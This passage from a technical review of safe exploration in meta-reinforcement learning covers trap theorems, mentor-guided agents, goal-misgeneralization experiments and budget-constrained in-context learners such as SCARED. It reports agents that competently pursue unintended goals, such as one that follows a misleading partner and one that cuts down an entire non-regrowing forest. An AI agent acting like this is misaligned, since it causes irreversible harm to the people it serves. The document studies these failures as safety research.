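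Even an agent with perfect weights cannot reliably solve some cases. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two environments that look the same at the start. In one, action *a* gives a reward of 1 per step and action *b* leads to a state that gives no reward forever. In the other, the effects are swapped. No algorithm can do well in both, because it can find out which environment it is in only by acting. A prior can improve the odds of guessing right, but the agent cannot recover from a wrong guess.

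### Agents that have to try everything

If no prior is safe to rely on, a designer might prefer an agent that eventually learns to act well in any environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI lacks this guarantee, and that adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling can help. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent with this guarantee will meet disaster in a dangerous world.

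The guarantee is called strong asymptotic optimality. An agent with policy π has it if, in every computable environment ν, with probability 1,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\right] = 0$$

Here *h*₍<t₎ is the history before step *t*. *V*^π is the agent's expected future reward from that point, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *V*\* is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. This standard is easy to meet because both values are measured from the same point. Even an agent in a trap meets it, since nothing it could do there would earn more. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that the standard counts a trapped agent as a success.

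The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, is that no sequence of actions leads to almost perfect reward forever. From this, Cohen and colleagues show by contradiction that the agent has to try everything over and over.

1. Suppose that the agent passes a certain fence again and again, but climbs it only five times and then never again.
2. Some computable environment is identical to the real one through the first five climbs and pays the maximum reward for ever after the sixth.
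3. The agent never makes the sixth climb, so its experience would be exactly the same in that environment.
4. There, it would miss out on perfect reward every time it passed the fence, and its shortfall would never shrink to zero. This contradicts the guarantee.

The last step needs the No Heaven assumption, because an agent that already had almost perfect reward would miss little by leaving the fence alone.

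The same argument works for any computable plan of any length, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Some of those plans are dangerous. If each attempt at one has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as *n* grows. The agent can avoid destruction only if opportunities for it stop coming up, in which case Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. This is harmless for a chess program that can't destroy itself, but an autopilot that can no longer crash has probably lost control of the aircraft. By the theorem, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. A slightly weaker version covers agents that become optimal only on average over time.

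A year earlier, the same three researchers had introduced Inq, an agent with the strong guarantee, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019). Before that, nobody knew whether an agent could have this guarantee. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, and the theorem applies to it as well.

Reinforcement-learning theory usually assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. Cohen and colleagues accept that this assumption has produced useful algorithms but warn that it may have misdirected research on dangerous environments. A slightly wrong assumption about noise usually makes an algorithm perform slightly worse, but wrongly assuming that every mistake is reversible can make it fail completely.

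### Why the theorem does not cover a meta-trained agent

The theorem applies to agents that are certain to become optimal in every computable environment, given unlimited time. RL² and AdA have no such guarantee. Their outer loops reward them over lifetimes of fixed length on particular tasks, so training gives them no incentive to keep trying an action that never increases reward in those tasks. The RL² agents that pulled Norman and Clune's safe arm a hundred times in a row did not try every action.

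The theorem is also about optimality in the limit. An agent can do anything over ten episodes and still count as one that would eventually become optimal, so we can't use the theorem to predict what happens within a finite lifetime.

The learned prior removes the step the proof depends on. An agent with the guarantee can't dismiss the possibility that a sixth climb leads to perfect reward. A Bayes-adaptive agent weighs that possibility by its probability and doesn't climb the fence if the probability is low enough.

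In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown step, after which it gives 1. The agent thinks there is a one-in-two chance that this step never comes and a one-in-four chance that the second action gives 1 from the start. If the step does come, it is likely to come early. With a discount of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, any later attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable, given their theorem.

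A meta-trained agent can therefore stop exploring, and whether it stops in time depends on its prior. The mismatch matters again here, because an agent that learned from resets that failure has little consequence might press Kosoy's unknown button straight away, even though no theorem requires it to.

RL² and AdA both choose actions partly at random, so an agent left running for long enough could also end up in a trap by chance. If every action keeps some minimum probability and a trap is always a few steps away, the chance of avoiding it shrinks towards zero over time, as in Shaik and Venkataraman's formula. Always taking the most probable action would remove this danger, but not the danger from probes the agent has learned to make.

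For developers, the theorem is mainly a warning about making an agent explore more thoroughly so that it can master any environment it meets. This tempting remedy brings the agent closer to those that the theorem does cover.

### Letting a mentor take the risks

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough from watching, it hands control to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best given what it has learned so far. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The proof assumes that Mentee's prior includes the mentor's true policy and that the agent doesn't become more and more far-sighted.

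A simplified version of Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares dispensed rewards, and each square had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor. It also earned more than Inq and two other agents with optimality guarantees, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

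Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could still generalise badly and destroy itself while merely doing what looks best. They compare a good mentor to a parent who keeps a child's surroundings safe enough that exploring them might break an arm but not a neck.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) addresses that gap with an agent that is pessimistic about its own actions. The designer can make it as likely as desired that the agent never causes a kind of event that hasn't happened before, without having to specify which events are bad. It too can match its mentor, but it has no practical algorithm except in very simple settings.

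Kosoy's result is stronger but less general. The agent can let an adviser choose any action, and it acts alone only when it is confident that the action is safe. The adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. When the set of possible environments is finite, both the agent's total loss compared with the best policy and the number of times it asks the adviser grow more slowly than the time over which it plans. This loss includes everything the agent loses by entering a trap, unlike the measure that treats a trapped agent as a success.

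A guarantee about average loss does not rule out catastrophe. If the risk of disaster is 1/2 on the first step, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, the average risk per step goes to zero, but the chance of surviving *n* steps is 1/(*n* + 1). *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore gives an algorithm for which the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero.

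Plaut and colleagues extend this line of work to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. Their agent asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is too unlike anything it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar situations. Over time it does nearly as well as the mentor and asks less and less often. However, the guarantee may require a very large number of steps to be useful if situations differ in many ways. With *n* dimensions and *T* steps, the total loss relative to the mentor may grow as fast as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average loss per step would take about four million times as many steps.

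Without a mentor, an agent can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to an action whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. If everything the agent meets is too far from its experience, it can avoid losses by abstaining, but it has no safe way to learn which actions are good.

Mentors could also help meta-trained agents, but the agents would have to learn in training that asking is worthwhile. In the button example, a mentor who knows which buttons are good raises the expected total to 6, with or without resets. That is 1 point more than the agent can expect on its own without resets, but only 0.4 more with them. If asking lowers the total by half a point, an agent trained with resets learns to press the button instead of asking. It might then carry that habit into a setting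 without resets, where asking would be better.

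## Do learned exploration habits persist in unfamiliar environments?

An agent that learned in training to press buttons rather than ask about them might keep the habit in a new environment or lose it. Much depends on what has changed. In the dark room, we can separate three kinds of change:

- *New instance:* the goal is on a square that it never occupied in training, but it is still equally likely to be on any square.
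- *Changed statistics:* in training the goal was nearly always along the north wall, and now it is nearly always along the south wall.
- *Changed consequences:* the room now has a pit, and nothing returns the robot to the centre if it falls in.

The robot can recover from changed statistics by searching further, but changed consequences may not give it a second chance.

The main tests of RL² and AdA used new instances, and both agents did well, so a learned search carries over to tasks that resemble the training tasks. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes learning a novel task from recovering one from training, and a good score on a new instance may require only recovery.

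### Moving the reward to the other arms

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* tests the effect of changed reward statistics on a bandit task with 10 arms and 100 pulls. The reward was more likely to lie under the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training, and under the even-numbered arms 95% of the time in testing.

Laskin and colleagues compared three agents. RL² learned from reward on the training bandits. Algorithm distillation learned to predict the pulls in recorded histories of the hand-written rule UCB. The third agent imitated only expert play. They scored each agent on a scale where 0 means no better than random pulls and 1 means as good as UCB.

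| Agent | Familiar bandits (mostly odd arms) | Reversed bandits (mostly even arms) |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | Learns reliably | Fails to learn |
| Algorithm distillation | Learns reliably | Learns nearly as well as UCB |
| Imitator of experts | Beats random pulls but does not learn reliably | Fails to learn |

The type of memory does not seem to explain the difference, because RL² generally did no better when Laskin and colleagues replaced its recurrent network with a transformer.

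A better explanation is that the two successful learners inherited different exploration strategies. Concentrating on the odd arms gave RL² more reward in training, so the outer loop would have favoured weights that encoded this preference. UCB, which has no such preference, tries all the arms and then shifts towards whichever give more reward, so a network that predicts its pulls has to keep track of the even arms too.

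However, a preference for odd arms should not have hurt performance so much on its own. Suppose one arm gives a point on every pull and the other nine give nothing. An agent that tries all the odd arms first finds the good arm on its third pull on average if that arm is odd, and on its eighth if it is even. Over 100 pulls, it would average 97.75 points on the familiar bandits and 93.25 on the reversed ones, a difference of only 4.5 points.

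If the payoffs are random, the agent needs more pulls to rule out the odd arms, so it loses more reward. But a Bayes-adaptive agent would eventually try the even arms, because 5% of its training bandits favoured them. RL² probably learned a search strategy cruder than a prior, without properly learning what to do when the odd arms pay poorly. This is an inference, because Laskin and colleagues report scores rather than individual pulls.

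Algorithm distillation coped with the reversal because it copied a general rule, but when mistakes are permanent, such a rule can be more dangerous than a narrower habit. Suppose that pulling one of the ten arms permanently ends the game. UCB starts by trying every arm once, so it would always pull that arm within its first ten pulls, and a faithful copy would do the same. An RL² agent that only ever tried the odd arms would be safe if the fatal arm were even.

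### An agent that learns by following

In the reversed bandit, RL² had to infer from missing rewards that its search was failing. Another agent kept its habit even though doing so brought a penalty at nearly every step.

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained an agent to move through a simulated 3D landscape and visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, which changes with every episode. The agent gets 1 point for whichever sphere it enters first. After that, it gains a point for each sphere that comes next in the order, forwards or backwards, and loses a point for each one that does not. After a mistake, the order continues from the wrong sphere. With five spheres, an order chosen at random has a one in twelve chance of being correct.

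In training, the agent was often joined by a scripted expert that knew the order in which to visit the spheres. The expert appeared and disappeared at random during the episode. The agent earned reward only for its own visits to spheres, not for following the expert. But a second training signal taught the network to predict the expert's position, so that it would attend to the expert. After training, the weights stayed fixed and the agent relied on a recurrent memory, as RL² does.

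The agent could learn the order by testing spheres or by watching the expert, and its training determined which method it acquired.

| Training | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| No expert | Avoids the spheres altogether |
| Expert always present | Follows, but cannot repeat the route alone |
| Expert comes and goes, in one small empty world with four spheres | Follows, then learns to remember the route, and finally tests orders for itself |
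| Expert comes and goes, in worlds that grow steadily harder | Follows and remembers, but still depends on the expert |

In the small world, the agent eventually did better than the expert. It tested possible orders, found a correct one and then took a shorter path between the spheres. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier account of the same work, explains why other agents never reached this stage. When an agent began to benefit reliably from its partner, the curriculum made the worlds harder, so following stayed worthwhile throughout training.

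*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) paired the agent trained in the growing worlds with an "anti-expert", a partner that always went to a wrong sphere next. The test worlds were 32 metres square, with obstacles and five spheres, and the partner no longer disappeared. The researchers ran 100 random seeds with each kind of partner, including an expert and one that moved at random.

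The agent followed the anti-expert and scored far worse than a random policy. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 in this world, but the agent kept losing reward. It received its past reward as an input, so it had evidence that it was going wrong.

That evidence would even have been enough to work out the correct order. Each of the five spheres has two correct neighbours and two wrong ones, and a penalty for moving between two spheres shows that they are not correct neighbours. If the agent followed the anti-expert through one full lap of five wrong moves, it would lose five points but learn all five wrong pairs. The other five pairs form the correct circuit, so the agent could then leave its partner and earn a point at every sphere for the rest of the episode.

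Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the habit persisted even after the partner left. When the partner showed a wrong route for half an episode and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating that route alone. In another test, two directions were correct and equally good, and the partner demonstrated one of them. Over 1,000 trials, the agent went the same way as its partner in every lap it completed.

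Following a partner is an inherited exploration strategy. The order is the unknown part of each task, and the agent learned to get it from a partner instead of by experiment. On this account, the agent is still trying to earn reward but relies on a bad source of information. Shah and colleagues instead describe the behaviour as the pursuit of an unintended goal, which is to imitate the demonstration. The experiments fit both descriptions.

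The penalties had so little effect because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. A prior that matched this training would give misleading partners zero probability, and Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero, however many penalties the agent receives. RL² was better placed in the bandit experiment because its training included some bandits with the reward under even arms.

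Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of partners, including noisy ones and some with different objectives, so that the agent learns whom to follow and when to explore alone. An agent that has learned to rely on good mentors may keep relying on a bad one. This would also be a problem for the proposal to let a mentor take the risks, because the safety guarantees for such agents assume that the mentor avoids disaster.

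### Part of a habit may survive without the rest

Bhoopchand and colleagues also tested the agent in worlds up to 20% beyond its training range. The expert was present for 900 steps and absent for the next 900. They divided the agent's score over the whole period by the expert's score in the first half. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing gets 1, and one that also remembers perfectly gets 2.

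The agent did well in most of these worlds, but its score fell below 1 when both the terrain and the obstacles went beyond the training range. In those worlds it still followed nearly perfectly, so its way of gathering information had survived, but it could no longer remember the route and use it later.

An agent that still experiments but forgets the results would have to repeat its experiments, which could be a problem where each one carries some risk. RL² showed a mild version of this behavior in its mazes.

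The agent's memory lasted well in familiar surroundings. In one test, it spent ten consecutive periods of 900 steps in the same world without a reset, or 9,000 steps in total, five times the length of a training episode. The expert was present only for the first period, and the agent continued to score well for several more. The test measured how long the agent could keep performing well, but it didn't cover permanent mistakes, because the agent could recover from any wrong sphere by going to a correct one.

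### How far does more varied training help?

Some bad habits disappear when training includes a little more variety. Shah and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level to collect a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far right usually ignored it and ran to the end when it was moved to the middle. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could collect them wherever they were.

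In a second example, an agent on a grid collected apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields to protect itself. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have collected apples instead. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, because the agent then encountered situations without monsters.

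These are ordinary reinforcement learners, but the lesson probably carries over to meta-trained ones. The remedy worked because the researchers knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues warn that developers will find it hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variety, especially for conditions that never changed in training. The reset is such a condition for many meta-trained agents.

Recorded data can narrow an agent's exploration in another way. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn many tasks from fixed datasets. The data for each task come from policies trained for that task. The network may learn to recognise the task by how those policies behaved, and then have trouble when it must rely on its own exploration. Qian and colleagues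 describe the resulting behaviour as rigid, with little exploration.

Suppose all the dark-room records with a northern goal show a robot walking north. A network trained on them might treat northward steps as evidence that the goal is in the north. If its own first steps happened to go north, it would become more confident that the goal is there, for no good reason.

Qian and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity from information theory:

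$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;X_t \mid X_b) + I(Z;X_b)$$

Here *Z* is the agent's summary of the task, and *X* is the record it has seen, made up of the states and actions (*X_b*) and the rewards and next states (*X_t*). *I* measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The first term on the right measures how much the summary captures about how the environment responds to actions, and the second measures how much it captures about how the recorded policy behaved.

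Their method, MetaSTAR, favours the first term by training a model to predict the result of each action. The agent then practises on these predictions. Because the predictions may be wrong, training also lowers the estimated value of actions that the records don't support. Qian and colleagues report better adaptation than earlier methods on tasks outside the training distribution and tasks with sparse rewards. The penalty might also make an agent more cautious, but it is meant to stop the agent from exploiting errors in the model. It would not discourage a dangerous action that was common in the records.

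A more ambitious aim is to train a learner that depends as little as possible on its training tasks. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues trained transformers to learn from examples in their context, with few built-in assumptions about how to learn. They wanted the transformers to work on datasets significantly different from those in training, much as gradient-based learning works on many kinds of data. Kirsch and others pursued the same aim for agents in a 2023 workshop paper, *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*.

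The 2022 work concerns prediction from given examples, so the learner never has to act to get information. For an agent, greater generality should help when the statistics change, as copying UCB did in the bandit. But an agent that assumes less about a new environment also has more to find out, so it will have more reasons to experiment unless it also retains some caution.

Adding tasks indiscriminately may not help much either. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) analyses agents that train on a broad range of tasks and then face a narrow part of it. The theoretical limit on their error barely improves when the extra training tasks are only weakly related to the ones they later face, and it can get worse. The button example led to the same conclusion about adding tasks that all have resets.

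### Useless failures and dangerous ones

A sceptic could accept that habits persist but doubt that they are dangerous, because an agent often just becomes useless when its learned way of exploring breaks down. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's observations upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When trained without an expert, the agent stayed away from the spheres. The agents that imitated experts in the dark rooms were similarly useless.

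A learned habit of asking for information can also persist with little harm. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, in which the computer first asks the user for both values. When they then gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it still asked, "What's 6?" The needless question wasted only a little of the user's time.

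*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes *capability misgeneralization*, in which an agent behaves incompetently in a new setting, from *goal misgeneralization*, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is still capable of the intended task, meaning a little retraining would produce the right behaviour, and its actual behaviour solves some other task well.

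The dangerous probing that worries safety researchers requires a similar combination. The agent must still be able to move, handle objects and carry out a plan, while its learned sense of which experiments are acceptable no longer fits. If those abilities fail too, the agent is unlikely to complete a long and harmful experiment. This is a good reason not to assume that every unfamiliar environment will make an agent reckless while leaving it competent.

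The agent with the misleading partner did meet the conditions, though, since it steered skilfully around obstacles on its way to the wrong spheres. This example is also stronger evidence than most of its kind, because the researchers discovered the problem in an existing agent instead of building one to show it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their other examples deliberately, so we can't infer from their collection how common such failures are.

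An agent's uselessness in an unfamiliar environment is weak protection against harm. The agent with the inverted view did no harm because standing still is harmless in that world. Better engineering could also weaken this protection. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with separate models of its environment and of reward. Improving the environment model makes the agent more competent, but if the reward model is wrong, the agent also gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. The same should hold for exploration. An agent that copes better with unfamiliar surroundings will fail less often through clumsiness, so any dangerous probes it still makes are more likely to succeed.

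### When mistakes become permanent

These experiments show that habits can survive a change in the statistics or in a partner's reliability, and that some surviving habits lower the agent's reward. But none of the experiments removed the resets or made errors permanent after meta-training, so they do not show how a meta-trained agent behaves when a single failed probe permanently ends its chances. Bhoopchand and colleagues list the absence of irreversible events among the unstated assumptions of their method.

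Theory can at least separate this change from the others. Simchowitz and colleagues measured the distance between two whole priors. Liu instead divides the mismatch between the training environment and the new one into its parts. One term in Liu's limit on the loss of reward is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\,D(P \,\|\, Q)}$$

where γ is the discount, *P* is the training environment and *Q* the new one. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two match and grows as events that were common in *P* become rare in *Q*. For a task of *H* + 1 steps, it satisfies

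$$D(P\,\|\,Q) \le D(\rho\,\|\,\rho') + (H+1)\max_{s,a}\left[D(\mathcal{P}\,\|\,\mathcal{P}') + D(r\,\|\,r')\right]$$

Here ρ is the distribution of starting states, 𝒫 is the rule for how actions change the state, and *r* is the reward. Marked symbols refer to the new environment. Moving the goal to the south wall changes only *r*, while turning a dead end into a trap changes 𝒫.

A small change in consequences can make the limit uninformative. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, a task lasts 100 steps and the discount is 0.99. The new environment is the same as the old one except that some action now has a 1% chance of leading to a trap. The mismatch term comes to about 142 points, although the agent could earn at most about 63. If an event that always happened in training, such as the repair of a broken machine, never happens afterwards, the divergence is infinite. With a limit this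 weak, the theory can't rule out that the agent will fail, though it doesn't prove that it will.

The experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* that comes closest to permanent loss uses an ordinary learner that keeps changing its weights. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops on a 10 by 10 grid that holds at most ten trees. The grid never resets, and new trees appear faster when more are standing. A new tree appears on about 9% of steps when one tree is left, but the chance drops to one in a million when there are none.

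At first the agent rarely managed to chop down a tree, so getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it chopped well, it cleared most of the grids and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when few remained, and both the forest and its reward recovered. When Shah and colleagues set the chance of regrowth on an empty grid to zero, the agent still cut down every tree and never recovered.

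The agent could not have learned from its earlier experience that chopping would become harmful, because this happened only after the agent had become skilful. Its recovery in the milder version depended on further changes to its weights. A meta-trained agent with fixed weights would have to rely on its memory of the current forest, and it would stop chopping in time only if its training had taught it to stop when the supply of trees shrinks.

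## Can an agent be trained to explore within safety limits?

In the experiments so far, any harm an agent did was measured only as lost reward, if at all. The tree-chopping agent had no reason to spare the forest until its reward had collapsed. Another approach gives the agent a separate measure of harm, sets a limit on it, and trains the agent to explore within that limit.

### A budget for harm

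After each action in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent receives a reward and a *cost*, such as 1 for stepping on an obstacle. The user sets a *budget*, the total cost the agent may incur in an episode.

Designers could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, but then enough reward can outweigh any amount of harm. If a robot cook loses 1 point for each cup it breaks and earns 10 for finishing a meal, it still gains a point when it has to break nine cups to finish. A budget of one broken cup applies no matter how many points the meal earns.

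Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, brought this idea to agents that learn with fixed weights. Over a lifetime of *K* episodes, they want the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le \delta \;\text{ for every episode } k$$

Here *G*ₖ is the reward in episode *k*, *C*ₖ is the cost in that episode, and δ is the budget. The limit applies to every episode separately, so it covers the early ones, when the agent knows least about the task. A limit on the final policy alone would not cover them. Because the per-episode limit applies only to the expected cost, the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed δ.

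### How SCARED learns to keep to the budget

Their method is called SCARED, for "Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual". Like RL², it trains a network on reward over whole lifetimes, with a transformer as the memory. That memory includes past costs as well as rewards. The network also receives the remaining cost budget at every step. If the user allows a cost of 5 and the agent hits two obstacles, the budget falls from 5 to 3, and it returns to 5 at the next reset.

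The outer loop has to combine the reward and all the limits in one training score. The standard method gives each limit its own penalty weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and raises the weight for as long as the agent breaks that limit. With one weight per episode, the designers would have to fix the number of episodes in advance, and the weights for later episodes would get fewer updates. Moeini and colleagues found this unstable, so SCARED uses a single weight λ for all episodes:

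$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} G_k\right] - \lambda \sum_{k} \big[\,\mathbb{E}[C_k]-\delta\,\big]_{+}$$

The brackets with a plus sign turn negative numbers into zero, so an episode that stays under budget adds nothing to the penalty. Suppose the budget is 3 and the agent's expected cost is 5 in the first episode and 1 in the second. The penalty is then 2λ. Without the plus sign, the first episode's 2 above the budget and the second's 2 below it would cancel, and there would be no penalty.

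The worst episode sets the pace at which λ changes. After each improvement of the policy, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \Big[\lambda + \eta\, \max_k \big(\mathbb{E}[C_k]-\delta\big)\Big]_{+}$$

where η is a step size. In the example, λ rises by 2η, and it keeps rising until even the most expensive episode is within budget. A finite λ is enough. Roughly speaking, if one unit of overspending can never gain the agent more than 0.4 points of reward, any λ above 0.4 makes overspending a bad trade.

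Moeini and colleagues prove a theorem about this procedure's fixed points, where further updates leave both the policy and the weight unchanged. At any fixed point, the policy meets the budget in every episode and earns as much reward as any policy that does. Conversely, every optimal policy is a fixed point for a large enough λ. The theorem assumes that expected reward and cost are bounded and change continuously with the policy, and that an optimal policy exists within the limits. It also assumes a zero duality gap, meaning the best score under hard limits equals the best score when suitable penalties replace them.

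The theorem doesn't show that training reaches a resting point, and Moeini and colleagues leave that proof to future work. Each update in the theory also requires the best possible policy for the current λ, which a neural network can only approximate. And the outer loop can estimate expected costs only on training tasks. So the theorem shows that SCARED has the right target, but it doesn't guarantee anything about cost in an unfamiliar environment, for which the evidence is experimental.

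### Hidden obstacles in unfamiliar places

The main test adds 25 hidden obstacles to the 9 by 9 dark room. The robot receives a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and a lifetime has 50 episodes.

Goals and obstacles lay mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edge in the test rooms. With the settings used, a corner square was about a tenth as likely to be drawn as a square next to the centre during training, and about ten times as likely in testing. Obstacles at the edge were therefore unusual in training but not absent. Moeini and colleagues' proof that the two distributions do not overlap holds only in the limit of an infinitely strict placement rule. The test changes where goals and obstacles are likely to be, but not the effect of an obstacle, which incurs a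 cost of 1 wherever it is and never stops the robot.

Two other sets of tasks use simulated robots. In one, a Point or Car robot drives to an unseen goal among unseen obstacles, again with the move from centre to edge. The robot has no range sensor, so it detects an obstacle only by reaching it. In the other, a two-legged HalfCheetah or a four-legged Ant runs under a speed limit that varies from task to task, and incurs a cost for exceeding it. The speed limits used in testing are new but come from the same range as those used in training.

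SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell over the lifetime in all five environments. Moeini and colleagues compared it with three other methods. Safe algorithm distillation imitates the learning histories of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard safe learner that applies an adjustable penalty to cost. The other two methods change their network weights at test time. MAML with a penalty subtracts cost from the reward and learns starting weights that a few gradient steps should adapt to a new task. SafeMeta, by Xu and Zhu, replaces those steps with one safe update computed from a formula.

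| Method | How it adapts to a new task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED | Through its memory | Reward rises and cost falls in all five environments |
| Safe algorithm distillation | Through its memory | Improves more slowly in the dark room; Point and Car gain reward without cutting cost; Ant loses reward as cost rises |
| MAML with a penalty | By changing its weights | Does not become both safe and successful in any environment |
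| SafeMeta | By changing its weights | Earns good reward in the running tasks but does not reduce violations |

Moeini and colleagues attribute the failure of the two weight-changing methods to their lack of memory of earlier episodes. That is plausible, since an agent can avoid a hidden obstacle only if it remembers where the obstacle was. SafeMeta was also tested outside the conditions its theory covers. Its safety guarantee assumes that the test task is known, as Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) observe in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*.

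The comparison has some weaknesses. The same team designed the benchmark and the winning method. The team describes the MAML and SafeMeta networks, which had about 205,000 parameters, as comparable in size to SCARED, but elsewhere reports about 6 million parameters for SCARED. The distillation data for the robots came from a learner with a cost limit of zero throughout, so the imitator had little chance to learn how behaviour should change under a higher limit.

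### Turning the budget up and down

SCARED trains with a budget drawn at random for each lifetime, from 1 to 15 in the dark room, so a user can change the budget later without retraining. Moeini and colleagues tried 100 budgets in each environment. Larger budgets led to more reward in every environment. The highest cost of any episode followed the budget closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within budget.

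None of the other methods responded in this way. The rewards and costs of MAML and SafeMeta barely changed with the budget. Safe distillation's reward in the dark room fell as its budget grew.

AdA's scores barely depended on how many episodes remained, but SCARED shows that training can make a learned exploration strategy respond to a numerical risk budget, at least within the range of budgets used in training. This may be SCARED's most useful result for inherited exploration.

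A large budget restrains the robot very little, though. A robot that spent its 30 steps on randomly chosen squares would hit about nine obstacles, so it would usually stay within a budget of 10 without any caution. Small budgets are a better test, and a later experiment showed that SCARED could become too cautious under them.

### Giving the imitator a better teacher

The poor results for safe distillation could mean that imitation is unsuited to safe exploration, or that the recorded learner was a bad one to imitate. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that the histories of PPO-Lagrangian show a policy improving under one fixed limit. These histories contain no examples of a learner searching for an unknown goal while using little of its safety budget, or growing more careful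 as that budget runs down.

They wrote a teacher that does both and knows no more about the task than the student does. In its search phase, it explores more when more budget remains and avoids places where it has already incurred a cost. The search ends at the first reward in the goal tasks and at the first cost in the running tasks. An expert policy then makes the best use it can of what the search found, within the remaining budget. In the dark room, for example, the expert takes the shortest known path on which it has never hit an obstacle.

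The designers write the search rule that the student imitates, so they decide how it will explore. This avoids a problem with ordinary distillation, in which the network also learns to predict a novice's mistakes. Drawing a new budget for each history, rather than using a single fixed budget, raised reward and lowered cost in the dark room and HalfCheetah.

Kwon and colleagues also added a correction, A-Lag, that acts after training. An extra part of the network predicts the immediate cost *ĉ* of each action, and the agent then chooses with probability

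$$\pi_{\lambda}(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{-\lambda \hat{c}(a)}$$

If two actions are equally likely at first, with predicted costs of 0 and 1, then a λ of 2 cuts the probability of the second from 50% to about 12%. After each episode, λ rises if the agent's total cost was above the limit and falls if it was below. The network's weights stay fixed.

Kwon and colleagues measured a lower average cost with A-Lag than without it in all five environments, and a lower final reward in four. They state that the method doesn't guarantee the agent will meet its budget. The predicted cost covers only the next step, so an action that is harmless now but leads towards a cliff carries no penalty.

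The correction can also come too late. λ starts at zero in a new environment, so the correction has no effect in the first episode and begins only after an episode has exceeded the safety limit. This delay is acceptable when each obstacle counts 1 toward the limit, but not when the agent can't recover from a single mistake.

### Checking each action before taking it

SCARED has no separate check on its actions. If the network gives a 5% chance to an action that is likely to exhaust the budget, the agent will sometimes take it. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check, called a *shield*, to SCARED.

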